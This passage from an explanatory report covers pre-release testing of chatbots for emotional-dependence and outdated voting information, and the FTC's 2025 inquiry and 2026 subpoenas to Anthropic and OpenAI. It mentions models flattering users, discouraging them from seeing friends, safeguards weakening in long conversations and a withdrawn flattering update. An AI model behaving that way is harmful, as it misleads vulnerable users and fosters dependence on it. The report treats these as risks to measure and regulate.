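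To assess the risk of emotional dependence, testers can check before release whether a model tends to flatter people, discourage them from seeing friends or handle a crisis badly. The simulated user should keep talking for hundreds of messages, because safeguards may weaken in long conversations. Actual dependence develops in a person over weeks, so the developer has to look for it in usage data or follow volunteers after launch.

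Tests of voting advice should focus more on how the model handles information that may be out of date than on how many facts it can recall. The tester can ask about a deadline that has recently changed and see whether the model looks it up, links to the election office or flags its answer as uncertain. The same test would work for tax rules or benefit claims. Testers also need to check the facts again before each election.

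### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Consumer protection authorities can act on these harms once a product is on the market. In the US this is mainly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can investigate any company for unfair or deceptive practices without a special AI law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

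The FTC opened a further probe in summer 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). Anthropic said the probe could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

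The reported demands don't single out manipulation or emotional dependence, though questions about safeguards could easily extend to both. The demands show that an existing agency can obtain internal records that no customer or outside researcher could get. Injured users can also sue, and a California court is now handling a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT together.

Both routes are slow. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, whereas the FTC's investigation had been running for months when the subpoenas became public. The agency also depends on what companies chose to measure. If a developer advertises a chatbot as safe for lonely people and its own tests show otherwise, those tests are good evidence of deception. A developer that never ran them has nothing to hand over, so a cautious lawyer has reason to advise against testing unless a review requires it.
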